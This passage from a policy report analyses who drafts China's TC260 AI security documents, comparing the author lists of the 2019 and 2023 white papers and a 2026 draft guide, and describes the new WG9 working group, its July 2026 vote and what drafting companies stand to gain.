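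The results of comments would be a better measure of openness. If TC260 regularly published logs like the one from 2016, outsiders could compare how often it accepted foreign and Chinese requests, and see whether the accepted changes affected the main requirements or only the wording.

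## Who drafts TC260's AI documents

Author lists also show who takes part in TC260's work. Two white papers on AI security, from 2019 and 2023, and a draft guide from January 2026 each name at least 20 organizations. The lists show whom TC260 credited but not what each organization wrote, so they are better evidence of access than of influence.

### The 2019 white paper

TC260 had no working group for AI in 2019, so SWG-BDS, its special working group for big data security, handled the subject. That group had published six national standards on data security and personal information since 2016. For TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the group drew heavily on a research project TC260 had set up the year before to study AI security risks and the standards China might need. The white paper is dated October 2019, but TC260 officially released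 it on 27 December, during a week of working group meetings, according to SESEC (2020).

At that point TC260 had standards for some uses of AI, such as iris and fingerprint recognition, but none for the security of AI itself. The white paper proposed six categories of future standards, from basic concepts to finished products.

Companies make up 21 of the 29 institutional authors. They include the internet companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, the device makers Huawei, Lenovo, OPPO and Vivo, and six information security specialists, among them 360 and Qi An Xin. The state-owned operator China Mobile and the insurer Ping An also took part. IBM, through its subsidiary IBM (China), is the only foreign company. The count overstates the number of separate interests, because Alibaba appears twice, as Alibaba (China) and Alibaba Cloud, and its affiliate Ant Financial is listed separately.

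Four universities (Tsinghua, Peking, Renmin and Sichuan) contributed, as did four state bodies: CESI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a security assessment centre in Shaanxi province and Inner Mongolia's big data administration. Companies outnumbered state bodies by about five to one, but CESI is listed first. The second of the 75 individual authors is Liu Xiangang, presumably the TC260 deputy secretary-general who met the European Chamber in 2016. The secretariat was evidently closely involved.

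Nine of the authors also describe their own security practices in an appendix: Baidu, OrionStar, Tsinghua, Yitu, IBM, Sangfor, 360, Alibaba and Huawei. In the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, these cases fill 17 pages, compared with 37 for the main text. The 360 and Huawei cases are about three pages each, and IBM's is about one. Tencent was an author but has no case in the appendix.

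The appendix let these organizations show the people who would write the standards which methods they already used. A company has less to change if a standard later follows its practice, and Wilson complained in 2020 that Chinese standards often followed what Chinese companies were doing. IBM had the same opportunity in the appendix as its Chinese competitors. But no source links a later requirement to any of the nine cases.

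### The 2023 edition

In May 2023, SWG-BDS published a second edition, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023). ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier, and the new edition paid much more attention to generative AI. The author list shrank to 20 organizations: 11 companies, five state research institutes and four universities. IBM (China) was again the only foreign participant.

Huawei, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu and OPPO all returned for the second edition, and Tencent took part through its cloud subsidiary. Of the six security specialists from 2019, only Topsec remained. The newcomers included the image recognition company SenseTime, the AI chip designer Enflame and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. 360 wasn't listed, and since this list doesn't end with "etc.", the company apparently had no official role. The second edition also dropped the appendix of company cases, leaving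 only lists of Chinese and foreign standards.

The second edition called for faster work on several standards, including one on the data used to train generative AI and another on how people label that data. Both came out in 2025, as GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674. The two standards already had working titles in May 2023, so the white paper may have described plans that TC260 had made elsewhere rather than influenced its choice of projects.

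TC260 then planned its AI work more formally. It released a governance framework for AI security in September 2024, which CAC endorsed, and in early 2025 it asked for comments on a draft system of standards to support the framework. SESEC (2025) gives the comment period as 26 January to 21 February, which is less than four weeks and includes the Chinese New Year holiday. Companies that were not already following the work had little time to respond to a plan for years of standards.

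### The January 2026 draft guide

In January 2026 TC260's secretariat issued *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft practice guide for organizations that use AI. It names 22 drafting units, most of them state bodies. They include CESI, the national computer emergency centre (CNCERT), CAC's data and technology support centre, and data or information centres under the ministries for education and emergency management. Two state banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, also took part.

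The list ends with six technology companies: ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, the video platform Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant.

| Type of author | White paper, 2019 | White paper, 2023 | Draft guide, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies, institutes and laboratories | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Universities | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Chinese companies, including state-owned ones | 20 | 10 | 8 |
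| Subsidiaries of foreign companies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total named | 29 | 20 | 22 |

Companies' share of the named authors fell from 72% in 2019 to 55% in 2023 and 36% in 2026, counting the two banks as companies. The documents have different purposes, so the decline alone doesn't show that the state was pushing companies out of AI standards. The white papers surveyed a technology, so companies that developed it were obvious authors. The 2026 guide gives advice to organizations that deploy AI and belongs to a series that will also include guides for particular sectors. Banks and ministry data centres are natural participants because they are likely to use AI themselves or to oversee sectors that do.

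The list also ends with "etc." (等), so TC260 may not have named every drafter. Foreign companies could be among those left out, as could Baidu, Tencent or 360. The document is a draft, and the final version may have a different list.

| Company | White paper, 2019 | Case in the 2019 appendix | White paper, 2023 | Draft guide, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
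| Ant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Tencent | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| 360 | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |

Huawei, Alibaba and Ant are the only companies on all three lists. CESI, which houses the secretariat, is the only state body on all three.

### The new AI security working group

TC260 began recruiting members for WG9, its AI Security Standards Working Group, on 20 March 2026. The group is to study existing AI security standards and how they are developing, propose a system of standards, and write the standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) describes the same announcement but translates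 the group's subject as "safety" rather than "security".

Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies could apply if they were legal persons registered in China, worked in the group's field, and accepted TC260's charter and its rules for working groups. As with committee seats, a foreign company can qualify only through a subsidiary incorporated in China, as Microsoft, Amazon and Siemens did. A representative office would not be enough, because it is not a legal person. The registration requirement excludes foreign AI developers that have no Chinese subsidiary, regardless of their expertise.

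According to SESEC, China's committee on integrated circuits set a condition similar to TC260's for its AI chip working group, whose members must work for organizations registered in China as legal persons.

WG9 first met during the Standards Week that opened on 31 March, 11 days after the call for members. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. He also spoke at that week's plenary session, as did Huawei's chief AI security expert, Li Tieyan, and an executive from the security company NSFOCUS. The plenary programme that SESEC published lists no speakers from foreign companies. Li is also vice-chair of a group on securing AI at ETSI, a European standards body.

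At that first meeting, the members discussed new proposals and five standards already under development. Three were ready as drafts for comment: a method for assessing how mature an organization's AI security is, a system for grading the risks of AI applications, and guidelines on AI and minors. An organization that joined in response to the March call could still comment on these drafts, but it had missed the early decisions about their scope. Some members may have worked on the drafts before WG9 existed.

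WG9 also took up two mandatory standards, and both show how much the group depends on CAC. One covers AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. CAC published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and final rules in April 2026, and the drafters now have to revise the standard to match. Members have debated how users should be able to delete a chatbot's memories and how to protect children, but they have to work within CAC's rules. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027, according to SESEC.

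The other mandatory standard sets basic security requirements for AI agents. CAC proposed it and China Mobile is leading the drafting. It will apply to agents on phones, computers and wearable devices or in the cloud, and will cover topics such as human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Critics, whom SESEC does not name, objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

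On 27 June, SAC (国家标准委, 2026) included the agent standard in a plan for 29 mandatory standards and allowed 18 months for the work, until December 2027. The plan puts CAC in charge, entrusts the work to TC260 and names three drafting units: China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT. Unlike many others in the plan, this list of drafting units does not end with "etc."

If the entry is complete, the mandatory standard's initial team was a state-owned operator and two state bodies. It included no foreign companies and none of the phone makers or private AI developers whose products the standard will govern. Others may join later, because TC260's 2019 participation measures require a leading organization to recruit participants after it takes on a standard. The standard is the only one of the 29 for which SAC planned an English version, which will help foreign suppliers comply but gives them no say in the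 text.

### The vote in July 2026

WG9 held its third full meeting of the year on 18 July at the Shanghai laboratory, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a post by a news digest account on the Chinese portal Sina. The three meetings took place in less than four months, a much faster pace than TC260's usual two Standards Weeks a year.

Members discussed progress on the agent standard and reviewed six guidance documents on the security of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. They then voted on whether to move the documents to the public comment stage. The vote presumably passed, since public comment was due to open next, but the post gives no count.

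The January guide's drafting units include bodies from all of these six sectors except government services. They may have been preparing the sector documents at the same time, which would help explain why the guide had so many drafting units.

The vote is unusual evidence that ordinary members of a TC260 working group have a formal say. According to the digest, WG9's "member organizations" took part, which apparently includes the foreign subsidiaries. But the digest does not name any voters, and it is a second-hand account from an outlet with no evident connection to TC260. Even if Microsoft and Siemens did vote, other organizations had already written the drafts, and the vote was on whether they were ready for comment.

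### What companies gain from drafting

The January guide shows why an AI supplier would want to be on a drafting team. Under the draft, an organization should grade its planned AI application on a five-level risk scale, then check that every company that builds or runs the system has a security maturity level at least as high as that grade. If a supplier falls short, the organization should either get it to improve or find another supplier.

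Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Volcano Engine all sell AI services to other organizations, so this advice could decide whether they win a contract. As drafters, they could argue about how strict it should be, and they learned of its contents before other suppliers did. The advice depends on two standards, one for risk grades and one for maturity levels, and WG9 discussed drafts of both in the spring. Membership of WG9 is therefore valuable even to a supplier that did not help draft the guide.

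Huawei has a further interest as a maker of AI chips. The guide refers readers choosing computing hardware to a separate practice guide on the security of AI accelerator chips. A supplier could gain or lose sales depending on what that document requires, though nothing shows that Huawei asked for the reference.

Foreign suppliers would benefit from drafting in much the same ways. But IBM's two known credits are for white papers, which set no requirements, so they are not evidence that IBM helped write any rule. Working on the papers did give IBM a chance to influence how TC260 thought about AI security and, in 2019, to present its own methods.

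### What the lists leave out

An organization credited with drafting a document may not agree with all of it. The 2023 white paper warns that AI systems with built-in values contrary to China's social consensus could harm the country's "online ideological security". IBM (China) is one of the 20 organizations credited, but an American company's subsidiary seems very unlikely to have proposed that passage. The white paper does not specify who wrote which part.

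The lists of individual drafters are not much more help, because they leave out employers. They do show some continuity. Yao Xiangzhen is listed first in both 2023 and 2026, and the next two people on the 2026 list, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting, also worked on the 2023 white paper. A few experienced drafters like these may influence the text more than most of the organizations listed with them, but we can't confirm that from names alone.

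Organizations can also influence a document without drafting it, by commenting on it. On 26 August 2026 TC260 opened seven draft standards for comment until 25 October, on subjects such as signal jammers and the security of industrial control systems. USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026) alerted American companies to the deadline. If TC260 changes a clause because of a company's comment, that company is not necessarily listed as a drafter.
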